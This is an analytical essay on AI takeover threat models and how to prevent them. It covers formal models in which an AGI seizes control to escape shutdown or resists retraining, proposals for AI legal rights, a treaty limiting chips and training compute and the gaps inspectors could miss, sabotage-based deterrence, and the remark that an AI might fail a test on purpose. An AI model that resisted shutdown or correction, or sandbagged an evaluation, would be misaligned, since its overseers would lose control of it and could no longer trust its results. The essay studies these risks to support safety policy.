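The last AI has no long-term stake in people and only one chance to take from them, so people produce only what they need to live on. That leaves almost nothing to steal, and an AI that wants more zinc has to pay in advance. Thompson adapts this from a study of traders and bandits in precolonial west central Africa. Let *E* be what the trade is worth to the AI, *I* what it gets by ignoring people, and *β* the fraction of the trade's value that remains after the wait for delivery. The AI pays if *β* × *E* ≥ *I*. If *E* is 50 and *I* is 30, *β* must be at least 0.6. A less patient AI ignores people, who go on living at subsistence.

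| People's position | What restrains the AI | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments can punish the AI | Sanctions | Punishment costs people less than the theft | The AI trades |
| The AI has rivals | People can leave | *δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T* | The AI skims |
| The AI has no rivals | Its own future income | *δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T* | The AI taxes |
| The AI has no long-term stake | People can stop producing | *βE* ≥ *I* | The AI pays in advance |

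Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI cares too little about the future. But an AI that taxes people who can neither resist nor escape has already taken over. Much of his optimism is therefore about how a superintelligence would rule.

The result also depends on the choices he gives the AI. It can trade with people, steal, skim, tax or ignore them, but it cannot kill them and replace them with machines. In the last case, he assumes that the AI does better by ignoring people who produce very little than by robbing them, which is reasonable if it wants their zinc but not if it wants the land they live on. He also assumes in that case that people are free to stop working, but an AI much stronger than any government could presumably use threats to make them work.

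### When an AI prefers to seize control

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, asks whether an AGI would seize control from a single human authority. At each time step, the AGI earns one unit of reward, and the authority has a probability *p* of shutting it down permanently. The AGI can end that risk by confronting the authority, at a one-time loss of *C* units of reward. Saklakov assumes that confrontation always succeeds. The AGI multiplies the value of a reward by *γ* for each step it has to wait, so a patient AGI has a *γ* close to 1.

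Staying under human control is worth 1/(1 − *γ*(1 − *p*)) to the AI. Seizing control at once is worth *γ*/(1 − *γ*) − *C*. It therefore prefers to seize control if *C* is below the threshold

*C*\* = *γ*/(1 − *γ*) − 1/(1 − *γ*(1 − *p*))

For an AI with a *γ* of 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown at each step, cooperation is worth about 50.25 and a takeover without losses would be worth 99. The threshold is the difference, about 48.75, so the AI would give up almost 49 steps' worth of reward to escape a 1% risk per step. With a *γ* of 0.9 and a 10% risk per step, it would give up fewer than four.

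Patience thus makes this AI more dangerous, whereas it makes Thompson's safer. Some alignment researchers favour short-sighted AIs because they should be less inclined to seek power, but Thompson warns that attempts to build them could backfire by encouraging theft. The two results are compatible because a patient AI has more to gain from escaping the off switch, but once it is in control it also has more to lose by ruining the people it taxes. A developer who had to choose would probably do better with the short-sighted AI, since preventing a takeover matters more than having a milder ruler afterwards.

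Saklakov then lets the human authority respond by either trusting the AI or shutting it down first, while the AI can cooperate or fight. If the humans trust the AI and it cooperates, both sides do well. If they trust it and it fights, it wins everything and they suffer a catastrophe. If they shut down an AI that would have cooperated, it gets nothing and they lose its help. If they try to shut it down and it fights, both sides do badly.

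Peace is not stable when the AI would gain from a takeover or break even. People who understand its incentives will not trust it, and an AI that expects them to strike has no reason to cooperate. Peace is possible when the AI would lose from a takeover, but people have to know that it would lose. If they wrongly suspect that it would gain, they may shut it down, and an AI that expects this has a new reason to fight.

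The formula shows how fear can cause the conflict both sides wanted to avoid. Suppose the patient AI would lose 20 units in a takeover. If it puts the risk of shutdown at 0.1% per step, its threshold is about 8 and it stays peaceful. If a public scare raises its estimate to 1%, the threshold rises to almost 49 and it attacks. It would attack at any risk above about 0.27%. Saklakov mentions this feedback but keeps the AI's incentive fixed when he analyses the game, so his theorem does not cover it.

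His assumption that takeovers never fail makes attack look too attractive. If a failed attempt instead led to permanent shutdown, the patient AI facing a 1% risk would prefer to fight only if its chance of success were above 50.25/99, or about 51%, even if the attempt had no other downside. Hardening could then deter it, as Carlsmith argues. Saklakov accepts that strong enough controls could deter an AI, but he puts more hope in alignment, which would make the AI regard a takeover as a loss by its own standards.

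### Legal rights for AIs

A deal would avoid the conflict if both sides could rely on it. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Corporations already have these rights, which do not depend on consciousness. The proposal is for "moderately powerful" AIs, which have some chance of escaping human control but would risk a great deal in an all-out conflict.

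Salib and Goldstein start from the present law, under which an AI is its developer's property. A developer has a strong reason to replace an AI that shares 40% of its goals with one that shares 80%. The AI has a reason to resist, and since police and governments would back the developer, it may see all of them as opponents. The developer gains from the replacement while everyone shares the risk of retaliation. They represent the result with invented payoffs:

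| | People attack the AI | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI attacks people** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **The AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

An attack by people includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. The two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by attacking whatever the other does. Both therefore attack, and each gets a payoff of 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would get if neither attacked. Threatening the AI with punishment does not help, because it already expects people to delete it.

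Giving the AI a right not to be deleted may not prevent conflict. In one version of the model, people continue to exploit the AI but treat it well enough that it gets 1,500 by obeying, compared with 1,000 by fighting. People get 3,500, so both sides accept the arrangement. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give the AI more than 1,000 of that to keep it obedient, leaving themselves less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. Respecting the right would also leave people worse off every day, so the AI would doubt that they meant to keep doing so. If they expected the AI to grow stronger, they would have a further reason to break their word while they could still win.

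The two sides also can't rely on a peace treaty, because if the AI broke it by destroying humanity, no court would be left to hear the case. Salib and Goldstein therefore rely on ordinary contracts, which are small enough for courts to enforce. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked. In their model, each trade gives each side 3 units. After 1,667 trades, each side has 5,001 units, slightly more than it could have won by a one-sided attack.

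The AI needs property rights to keep what it earns, and a right to sue so that nobody can extract better terms by threatening to destroy it. Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs rights to improve or copy themselves, or to keep their activities private. Millions of unsupervised copies could upset the balance, and secrecy would make it harder for people to judge an AI's strength.

They support the idea with evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who were given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But the gap between these groups was far smaller than the gap between people and a superintelligence.

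The figure of 1,667 also ignores the AI's impatience. Salib and Goldstein think impatience would generally just increase the number of trades required, but if the AI is impatient enough, no number of trades is sufficient. If it values each successive trade 1% less than the one before, an endless series is worth only 3/(1 − 0.99), or 300, well short of 5,000. For the total to exceed 5,000, the discount would have to be below 0.06% per trade. This may be realistic if there are billions of trades a year, but the model does not establish it.

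Past trades also do not protect anyone. An AI that has earned 5,001 units could keep them and attack the next day. It will refrain only if future trade is worth more to it than an attack, and this must remain true as the AI grows stronger and people have more for it to seize. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge part of this when they say cooperation requires a game with no fixed end.

Even if future trade is valuable enough, conflict remains possible. A side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by trading. Let *V* be the value of future trade to the AI and *q* the chance it gives to an attack by people. Trading is better for it if

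*V*(1 − *q*) > 5,000(1 − *q*) + 1,000*q*

If *V* is 6,000, the AI trades as long as it puts the chance of an attack below 50%. If *V* is 10,000, that threshold rises to about 83%. More valuable trade therefore lets each side tolerate more suspicion, but rights do not remove the danger of mutual fear that Saklakov describes.

### What people could still sell

All of this assumes that people have something the AI wants. A superintelligence might soon do every job better than humans can, and Salib and Goldstein agree that their scheme fails if human labour becomes worthless. They expect people to stay better at some tasks for longer than many suppose, perhaps because human hands are more sensitive than robots' or because some training data is hard to obtain, but they expect that advantage to eventually end.

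Their main reply is comparative advantage. Alice, a tax lawyer, earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs an hour and charges $300. Alice still hires Betty, because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. Similarly, an AI whose goal is to discover prime numbers might hire people to maintain its servers, even if it could do that better too, because maintenance would take computing time away from finding primes. Thompson makes a similar argument about an AI with interstellar engineering to do.

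The argument works only if people do not use up whatever the AI is short of. An AI short of computer chips could gain by hiring people, since they do not need chips to survive. But people do need energy, and Salib and Goldstein say that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

Comparative advantage explains why hiring people can be better for the AI than ignoring them, but the AI could also replace them. Suppose a worker's labour is worth 5 units a year to the AI, and the land and power that support the worker would be worth 20 if the AI gave them to robots. The AI would gain by hiring the worker, but it would gain more by evicting them. The lawyer in the example doesn't have this option, because the lawyer cannot seize the accountant's house.

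People could sell resources instead of labour, but only until they ran out. Thompson says an AI that needed nothing from people would have little reason to rob them. Its pollution might still poison them, so he suggests that they could pay it to pollute less. This suggestion seems to contradict his premise, since an AI that wants nothing people have would not accept their payment.

### Promises and threats

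People could break a bargain too, for example if a later parliament abolished AIs' rights or taxed away everything they earned. Salib and Goldstein reply that governments seldom do this to foreign companies or immigrants, who often cannot vote, because it would destroy the benefits of dealing with them. They also argue that law would matter in such a conflict, because police, judges and company directors mostly follow it and it gives millions of people a shared expectation of what the others will do.

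That gives an AI good reason to expect people to keep their contracts, but it gives people less reason to trust a superintelligence that could overpower the courts. Until an AI can do that, owning property gives it something to lose, so fines could deter it even if the threat of deletion could not. Thompson's last two cases don't need courts, but his scheme of payment in advance requires people to act together. If most people refuse to produce a surplus but a frightened minority gives in, the AI gets some of its zinc without paying.

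Threats become harder to make as the AI grows stronger, and Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI able to reliably overpower people might risk nothing by attacking them. They suggest threatening it with a "dead hand", a system that would automatically destroy resources the AI wanted if it took over. The name comes from a Russian system that could reportedly launch nuclear weapons after the country's leaders were dead. A dead hand would reduce what the AI gained from conquest, even if it was certain to win. But the AI might disable the system first, a false alarm might set it off, and it would have to destroy things that people also need.

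An AI that expects to become much stronger can also keep a deal for now and break it later. Deals therefore look most useful with early AIs that still need human labour and could lose a fight with people. A deal could give such an AI a reason to report its disagreements instead of escaping, but people would need another form of protection before the AI became too strong for the deal to hold.

### Peace between people

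Conflict between people could make conflict with an AI more likely. A government that expects a war has reasons to give its AI weapons, train it to deceive and defeat human opponents, and supervise it less so that it can act faster. If that AI turned against its makers, it would already have much of what it needed to take over. Governments at peace would have less reason to build such an AI and could cooperate more easily against one that escaped.

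Saklakov discusses part of this argument. A group that fears another will use an AI against it may try to capture that AI or build its own. Rival groups might also offer an AI rewards for its loyalty, so even a fairly well-aligned AI could gain from a confrontation. Armies fear each other in the same way. *Global, selective, or both?*, an article on international cooperation, reports that a US commission opposed giving up autonomous weapons unilaterally because enemy countries would not do the same. The article concludes that only global agreements can prevent such arms races.

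Rivalry between AIs is harder to judge. Thompson expects it to protect people, because they can leave a greedy AI for a less greedy one. But Saklakov conjectures that a single AI with something to gain from a takeover could start a conflict that drew in all the others. Such a war could well harm people even if none of the AIs particularly wanted to, and people could hardly move to a rival's territory during the fighting.

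Saklakov proves nothing about several groups or several AIs, and leaves both to future work. In his simpler model, humanity is a single player with no internal conflicts, and the patient AI still attacks whenever its losses from a takeover would be low enough, so peace among humans could achieve little by itself.

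## Preventing superintelligence from being built

Most defences weaken as AI grows stronger, and a bargain with a superintelligence would probably last only as long as the superintelligence needed people. Several authors therefore conclude that nobody should build one until we know how to make it safe. Vermeer's study of emergency options led him to put more weight on prevention. Seth Herd thinks only nonproliferation or a benevolent takeover would work in the long run.

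Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), four researchers at MIRI, make the fullest case for prevention in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They doubt that developers will solve alignment before they build an ASI, and they call better defences a noble but insufficient aim. They argue that biological weapons may always favour the attacker, that AIs may attack software before defenders finish repairing it, and that a superintelligence might invent weapons nobody foresaw.

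They consider it overwhelmingly likely that at least one new technology will be both catastrophic and too hard to defend against. They give no calculation, but if AI produced fifty powerful technologies, each with an independent 5% chance of being both, the chance of at least one such technology would be about 92%.

Even if all this is right, it shows only that defence is a poor option. To conclude that people should concentrate on prevention, one also has to assume that prevention is more feasible. Let *h* be the chance that prevention holds for as long as necessary, and *d* the chance that people survive if it fails. Their overall chance of survival is

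*h* + (1 − *h*) × *d*

Suppose *h* is 10% and *d* is 5%. Raising *h* by one percentage point adds 0.95 points to the chance of survival, and raising *d* by one point adds 0.90. The gains are nearly equal because prevention and defence are both weak, so the weakness of defence hardly affects the choice between them, and people should work on whichever is easier to improve. If *d* were 50%, raising *h* by one point would add only 0.5 points. Prevention is therefore more valuable when defence is less likely to work, though no easier to achieve.

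Prevention might be easier than defending against a superintelligence that already exists, because the opponents are people, who are no cleverer than the inspectors, and because today's most capable AIs need large buildings full of expensive chips. But Scher and colleagues say that nobody, anywhere, can be allowed to build an ASI even once, and they admit that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, their main model, has not met that standard. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea left it and did the same. If a ban on superintelligence had a 1% chance of failing each year, it would have about a 26% chance of failing within thirty years. However, inspectors can still stop an illegal project if they discover it before it is finished, whereas nobody can reverse a takeover.

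### A treaty on chips and research

Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead a coalition that would eventually include almost every country. Their draft agreement defines an ASI as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No one can test for that ability before the AI exists, so the draft limits the computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual calculations. It also limits how many chips anyone can keep together without inspection, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100.

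| What somebody wants to do | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Train a new AI with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Give an existing AI more than 10²³ FLOP of further training | Forbidden |
| Train with more than 10²² FLOP but within those limits | Requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and only approved methods |
| Train with less than 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval or monitoring |
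| Keep more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, together | Allowed only in a declared and monitored facility |

The limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the limit for a new AI. Between 50 and 100 existing models already exceeded it. People could keep using these but not develop them much further. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous AI.

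An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the coalition. It could make new decisions only if its members agreed, and each member could veto decisions by the technical body that runs the inspections. In an emergency, that body's director could tighten a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. This arrangement would give the two governments great power over everyone else. Scher and colleagues defend it on the grounds that it reflects who leads in AI.

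Each country would have 120 days to find and register its larger groups of chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Inspectors would then use cameras, power measurements and repeats of declared calculations to check what the registered chips were doing. They might also require slow cables between chips, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished AI. If inspectors could not verify what a group of chips was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

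New chips should be easier to track than old ones because TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and ASML, a Dutch company, is the only supplier of the machines that print them. Countries outside the agreement could not ordinarily buy AI chips or the equipment to make them, which would give them a reason to join.

The draft would also restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread over scattered computers, and more efficient AI chips. It would still allow AI for specific purposes such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars. Inspectors would interview researchers, track their employment and place auditors in some organisations. The leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are essential to the most advanced work. The International Science and Technology Center set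 a precedent when it was founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs.

If a country openly broke the rules, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project directly. The restrictions might last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting them once alignment researchers have had several years of success and there is a consensus that their methods would work on a superintelligence.

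### What inspectors could miss

The chips most likely to escape inspection are those in small data centres. Scher and colleagues give rough judgements of how hard it would be to find groups of different sizes. They also estimate that 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. Larger groups working with the same efficiency would take much less time:

| Number of hidden H100s | How easily authorities could find them | Time to reach the 10²⁴ limit |
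|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easily | about 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably quite easily | a little over a day |
| 1,000 | Unclear | about 12 days |
| Under 100 | Perhaps with great difficulty | at least 4 months |

A hidden group of 1,000 chips could therefore exceed the ban's computation limit in under two weeks and reach about thirty times that limit in a year. The limit is deliberately low, so exceeding it would not necessarily produce a superintelligence. But the detection methods work best on the largest projects, and a government could cheat by hiding several smaller ones. Scher and colleagues call it a "significant challenge" to be confident that no country is running a secret project.

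Advocates of prevention hope that whistleblowers will report secret projects, and suggest offering them money and asylum. If a secret project employed 200 people and each had an independent 2% chance of reporting it, there would be about a 98% chance of at least one report. The chance would be much lower in a country that threatened employees' families, because the same fear would keep all the employees quiet.

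Better training methods are a harder problem than hidden chips. According to Scher and colleagues, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, an AI that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years. Sixteen H100s, the most that anyone could keep without inspection, could complete that training in about a week. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by about a factor of seven.

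This is why they want to restrict research, although they say doing so is normally a bad idea. Without these restrictions, the limits on chips would have to tighten every year. But new ideas are hard to detect, because they don't use much electricity or show up in satellite photographs, and one person can leak them.

A third weakness, which they acknowledge, is that delay would make the halt harder to enforce. They want it to begin before anyone trains an AI that can do much of the AI research itself. After that, inspectors would have to check how people used existing AIs as well as whether they were training new ones. In August 2025 they thought existing AIs were not obviously capable enough for this to matter. But by November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, was describing coding as "nearly solved", according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to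 Artificial Superintelligence*. The proposal may therefore need stricter monitoring than its draft provides.

The largest obstacle is political. Scher and colleagues say that governments do not yet want such an agreement. If the United States stopped alone, they estimate, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about other countries, the next competitor might take a couple of years. They therefore propose starting with measures that build trust and adding restrictions in stages. They believe leaders would act if they understood there was even a 10% chance of human extinction. This may be too hopeful, because leaders can accept that figure and still fear a rival's AI more, particularly if they think the rival will cheat.

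### How much surveillance prevention requires

If training methods kept improving at the same rate for nine years, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about five. Preventing superintelligence would then mean watching anyone who could afford a few chips. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considered what such a world would require.

Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn mostly useful inventions and some that do both good and harm. A "black ball" would be an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. His best-known example is "easy nukes", nuclear bombs that anyone could make at home from common materials. If such bombs had been possible, cities would not have lasted long, because among billions of people some would always be willing to use them.

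According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing something that almost everyone opposes, countries cannot reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so much that some will act destructively. Bostrom does not claim to have proved the hypothesis.

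One remedy is to halt dangerous research, but Bostrom doubts that the world could do this completely. The alternatives he takes most seriously are much stronger policing, which could stop a crime before it happens, and much stronger global governance. His example of such policing is a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Computers analyse the recordings and alert an officer if somebody appears to be making a forbidden weapon. He presents this as a thought experiment and warns that a tyrant could use the same system to stay in power.

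Scher and colleagues are trying to avoid that world. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and say it would certainly not be morally desirable. They hope to keep superintelligence expensive, so that governments need to monitor only data centres, chip factories and at most tens of thousands of researchers. On this view, restricting what a few people may study allows governments to leave everyone else alone. But if somebody published a cheap method despite the ban, governments would have to choose between Bostrom's kind of policing and giving up on prevention.

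Critics object that even the limited version could help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse centralised chips, monitored training and lists of researchers. They reply that the present course is much worse, because if a company built an aligned superintelligence, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They add that governments already inspect nuclear plants, control exports and keep some nuclear research secret. They also argue that shared control, narrow powers and openness would reduce the risk of abuse.

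This reply is reasonable but incomplete. It compares the treaty with a world in which somebody aligns a superintelligence, which the same paper describes as unlikely. If alignment fails, the argument for the treaty is human survival, which has to be weighed against the loss of some liberty. The proposed powers are not mild, and one footnote suggests that governments might explore treating a researcher's deliberate attempt to build an ASI as a crime against humanity. Courts could oversee such powers in a democracy, but China, whose participation is essential, would have few independent checks on how it used them.

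### Sabotage instead of a treaty

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that voluntary pauses cannot stop the competition between states. They propose a form of prevention that does not require rivals to trust each other, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, a state that tries to use AI to dominate the others can expect them to sabotage its project. The threat is meant to deter governments, rather than the AI itself.

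The other states would have a motive whether the project succeeded or failed. If the leading state lost control of its AI, everyone would be in danger, and if it kept control, it could impose its will on them. They could respond in steps:

1. Spy on the project to find out how advanced it is.
2. Sabotage it secretly, for instance by spoiling a training run so that the resulting AI performs poorly.
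3. Attack it openly through computer networks, perhaps by disabling the power or cooling of its data centres.
4. Strike the data centres with conventional weapons.
5. Threaten other things the state values, at the risk of a wider war.

Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM "already describes" the situation of the leading AI powers, because sabotaging an AI project is much easier than completing one. Training depends on large, visible buildings, a steady supply of power and thousands of employees, any of which a hostile state might reach. They compare this to nuclear deterrence, which rests on what each side can do and doesn't need a treaty. In their executive summary, however, they say only that states are "already approaching" such a situation. This seems closer to the truth, because deterrence also requires the leading state to believe that its rivals would notice its project in time and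 would risk retaliation to stop it.

One of their own historical examples should make readers cautious. They mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but it did not, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. American leaders held back even though China was far weaker and they had good reason to fear a new nuclear rival.

Three analysts at RAND, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, criticised the proposal soon after it appeared. They argued that a major AI programme might present hundreds of targets, more than a state could destroy without nuclear weapons. They also doubted that intelligence services could reliably tell how close a rival was to a breakthrough.

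*Superintelligence Strategy* at least partly answers both objections. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a range of attacks that starts with covert cyberattacks and ends with physical strikes, and a saboteur who corrupts one crucial training run need not destroy every building. To make the system more stable, they recommend that states communicate their escalation steps clearly, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see into them. This openness would reduce the risk that a state attacks because of a mistake.

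The answer to the first objection works better for delaying a project than for preventing it. Suppose an attack destroyed 90% of a state's computing power. With methods improving threefold each year, the state could recover its lost ability in about two years without replacing any chips. A two-year delay could still deter a government that wanted to win a race, but its rivals would have to be ready to attack again. The state would also move its remaining chips underground and spread them out, making the next attack harder. If its AI later escaped, it would also be harder to shut down, because the authorities would have more places to switch off.

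Intelligence-gathering is a worse problem. In nuclear deterrence, a state retaliates after an obvious attack, but under MAIM it has to act on a judgement about what a rival's project might become. Suppose one large AI project in twenty is a real bid for dominance, and spies identify 80% of these bids but also wrongly accuse 10% of ordinary projects. Only about 30% of the accused projects would then be real bids. A cautious state would often wait too long, and a nervous one would attack ordinary commercial projects. Openness would help, but a state that expects sabotage has reason to hide its data centres, and persuading it to open them to inspection would take much of the trust that MAIM was meant to replace.

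MAIM discourages any one state from pulling far ahead, but it does not forbid superintelligence. Several states could advance at about the same pace until all of them had an AI they could not control. Hendrycks and colleagues also propose keeping advanced chips and AIs away from terrorists, and strengthening the economies and armies of the states that follow their strategy. Strengthening these states could speed up AI development. MAIM helps against a rogue AI only if governments treat a rival losing control of its AI as seriously as a rival winning the race.

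### Riding out the race

Two of the RAND critics have since helped develop alternatives. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. He worries that the United States or China might come to believe that the other is about to reach superintelligence.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026) develop the idea of resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They argue that an all-out race is dangerous largely because each side expects the first state with AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They base their answer on the Cold War, when a country whose nuclear forces could survive a surprise attack, or "ride it out", had less reason to fire first in a crisis. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt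 and to prepare to counter an opponent's new AI-enabled weapons, so that it could see what a rival's AGI can do before deciding how to respond.

Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout is a plan to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to leave leaders with as many choices as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down. One country can begin it without persuading or threatening any other, which is an advantage over both the treaty and MAIM. It should also reduce the panic that might lead to a preventive attack.

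But the strategy assumes the opposite of what Scher and colleagues assume, that a country can survive whatever happens and adapt. That is plausible if the danger is a hostile state with somewhat better AI. Surviving an attack by a mature superintelligence that nobody controls would require defences that most authors in this field think nobody has. Reducing fear between governments would still help prevent a loss of control if it made them willing to test their AIs for longer, but the strategy doesn't require longer testing.

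### Bans and pauses at the end of 2026

No government has banned superintelligence, but legislators in two countries have proposed bans. In 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely. In September 2026, the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Later that month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the United States.

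The American bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* says the bill defines superintelligence as any AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains" or could destroy or disempower humanity. As with the MIRI draft, nobody could tell with confidence before training an AI whether it would meet this definition, so the pause may matter more than the ban. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that the bill would also make international agreements and export controls part of American policy. The bill could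 not bind other countries, however.

Several employees of leading AI companies supported the bill, but it had little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress when it appeared. The day before, President Trump had told the United Nations that his government would encourage superintelligence and "not rein it in". He was probably talking about AI in general, since he had also ordered officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". That makes his position no less of an obstacle, because someone who opposes restrictions on AI as a whole is unlikely to agree to the much stricter ones in the MIRI draft. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, a statement for the Future of Life Institute, welcomed other leaders' calls for a slower pace and more coordination but said the urgency required practical solutions.

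The United States and China have since reached one narrow understanding. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The only public source was an interview with the American treasury secretary, and no written statement after the talks mentioned it. During the same trip, Trump repeated his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation". The two governments can therefore discuss limits on AI, but this understanding includes no inspections and does not restrict what anyone may build.

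Talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons tested more directly whether many countries could agree on binding rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the talks ended on 21 November with a decision to keep working on a possible accord until 2028. Most countries supported work towards a treaty, but activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. The physicist Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, complained that states had been discussing the subject for fourteen years.

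The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons are a discouraging but inexact precedent for an agreement not to build superintelligence. An army that gives up autonomous weapons loses something it believes it can control, whereas an uncontrolled superintelligence would also endanger the country that built it. Governments that believed this would have a stronger reason to agree, but they would also have much more to verify. The Geneva talks have not produced binding rules even for weapons that already exist.

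The day after those talks ended, Wang published an essay saying he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. According to TheWrap, he criticised the "lazy" belief that superintelligence is inevitable and that developers need only work out how to build it safely. He also said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wanted all laboratories to spend most of their computing power on serving customers instead of on AI that improves itself. Meta had delayed its Muse model for months to work on safety. Meta made these choices voluntarily, and Wang asked the industry to change course but did not call for a legal ban.

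Others used his essay to demand a pause. Representative Yassamin Ansari called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and said this could not wait until 2027, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, had recently warned that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act. MAIM was based on the assumption that states would keep building more powerful AI and watch one another closely enough to prevent disaster, but one of the three people who proposed it now doubts that anyone could control the AI they might build.

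## How far a defence can be tested in advance

Security engineers usually test a defence by attacking their own systems, repairing whatever breaks and attacking again. Nobody can do this with a superintelligence, because none exists yet. Barten and Martin admit that the field therefore depends on extrapolation, analogy and thought experiments. Defenders can practise against weaker attackers, such as human hackers or today's AIs, but a defence that stops these may not stop a much stronger one. If it then fails against a superintelligence, people may no longer have the power to repair it.

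Engineers can trust a dam that has never faced a thousand-year flood because they can calculate the effects of such a flood from those of smaller ones. A defence against superintelligence is harder to assess in advance. Tests against weaker AI systems may not show what a superintelligence would do, and unlike a flood, a superintelligence could study the defence and attack its weakest part.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) compares the views of Roman Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun. Yampolskiy argues that people can recover from mistakes in cybersecurity but get no second chance with an existential risk. LeCun argues that countermeasures have historically followed technological breakthroughs, so he expects a long contest in which each side keeps adapting to the other. The historical record supports LeCun, but it consists entirely of contests in which humanity survived and could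 try again.

### What a test can show

If a defence stops all 100 attacks in a test, defenders can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of similar attacks would succeed, because a defence with a 3% failure rate would have only about a 5% chance of stopping all 100. The calculation does not apply to a stronger attacker, however many more tests are run with the same attackers. An AI that wanted to take over might also lose a test on purpose.

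A test that a defence fails is more informative than one it passes, because if a weak attacker gets through, a stronger one almost certainly could too. Tests can therefore show that a defence is inadequate, but not that it would stop a superintelligence. They can also show roughly how strong an attacker has to be to break through today, and whether repairs have raised that level. This is much of what a defender needs to know about an early attacker, whose abilities would be close to those of AIs that people can already study.

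### A rehearsal for officials

RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise tested the people who would have to respond. Smith and colleagues ran it four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Each run took two hours, and the players acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, which advises the president in a crisis. Of the 50 players, seven were current or former senior officials, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

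In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. Similar attacks are happening abroad, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls. The agents have spread worldwide and begun to take over factories, and they do not communicate.

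The players' biggest problem was attribution, because the response they wanted depended on who had attacked:

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | Position of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and prepare to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
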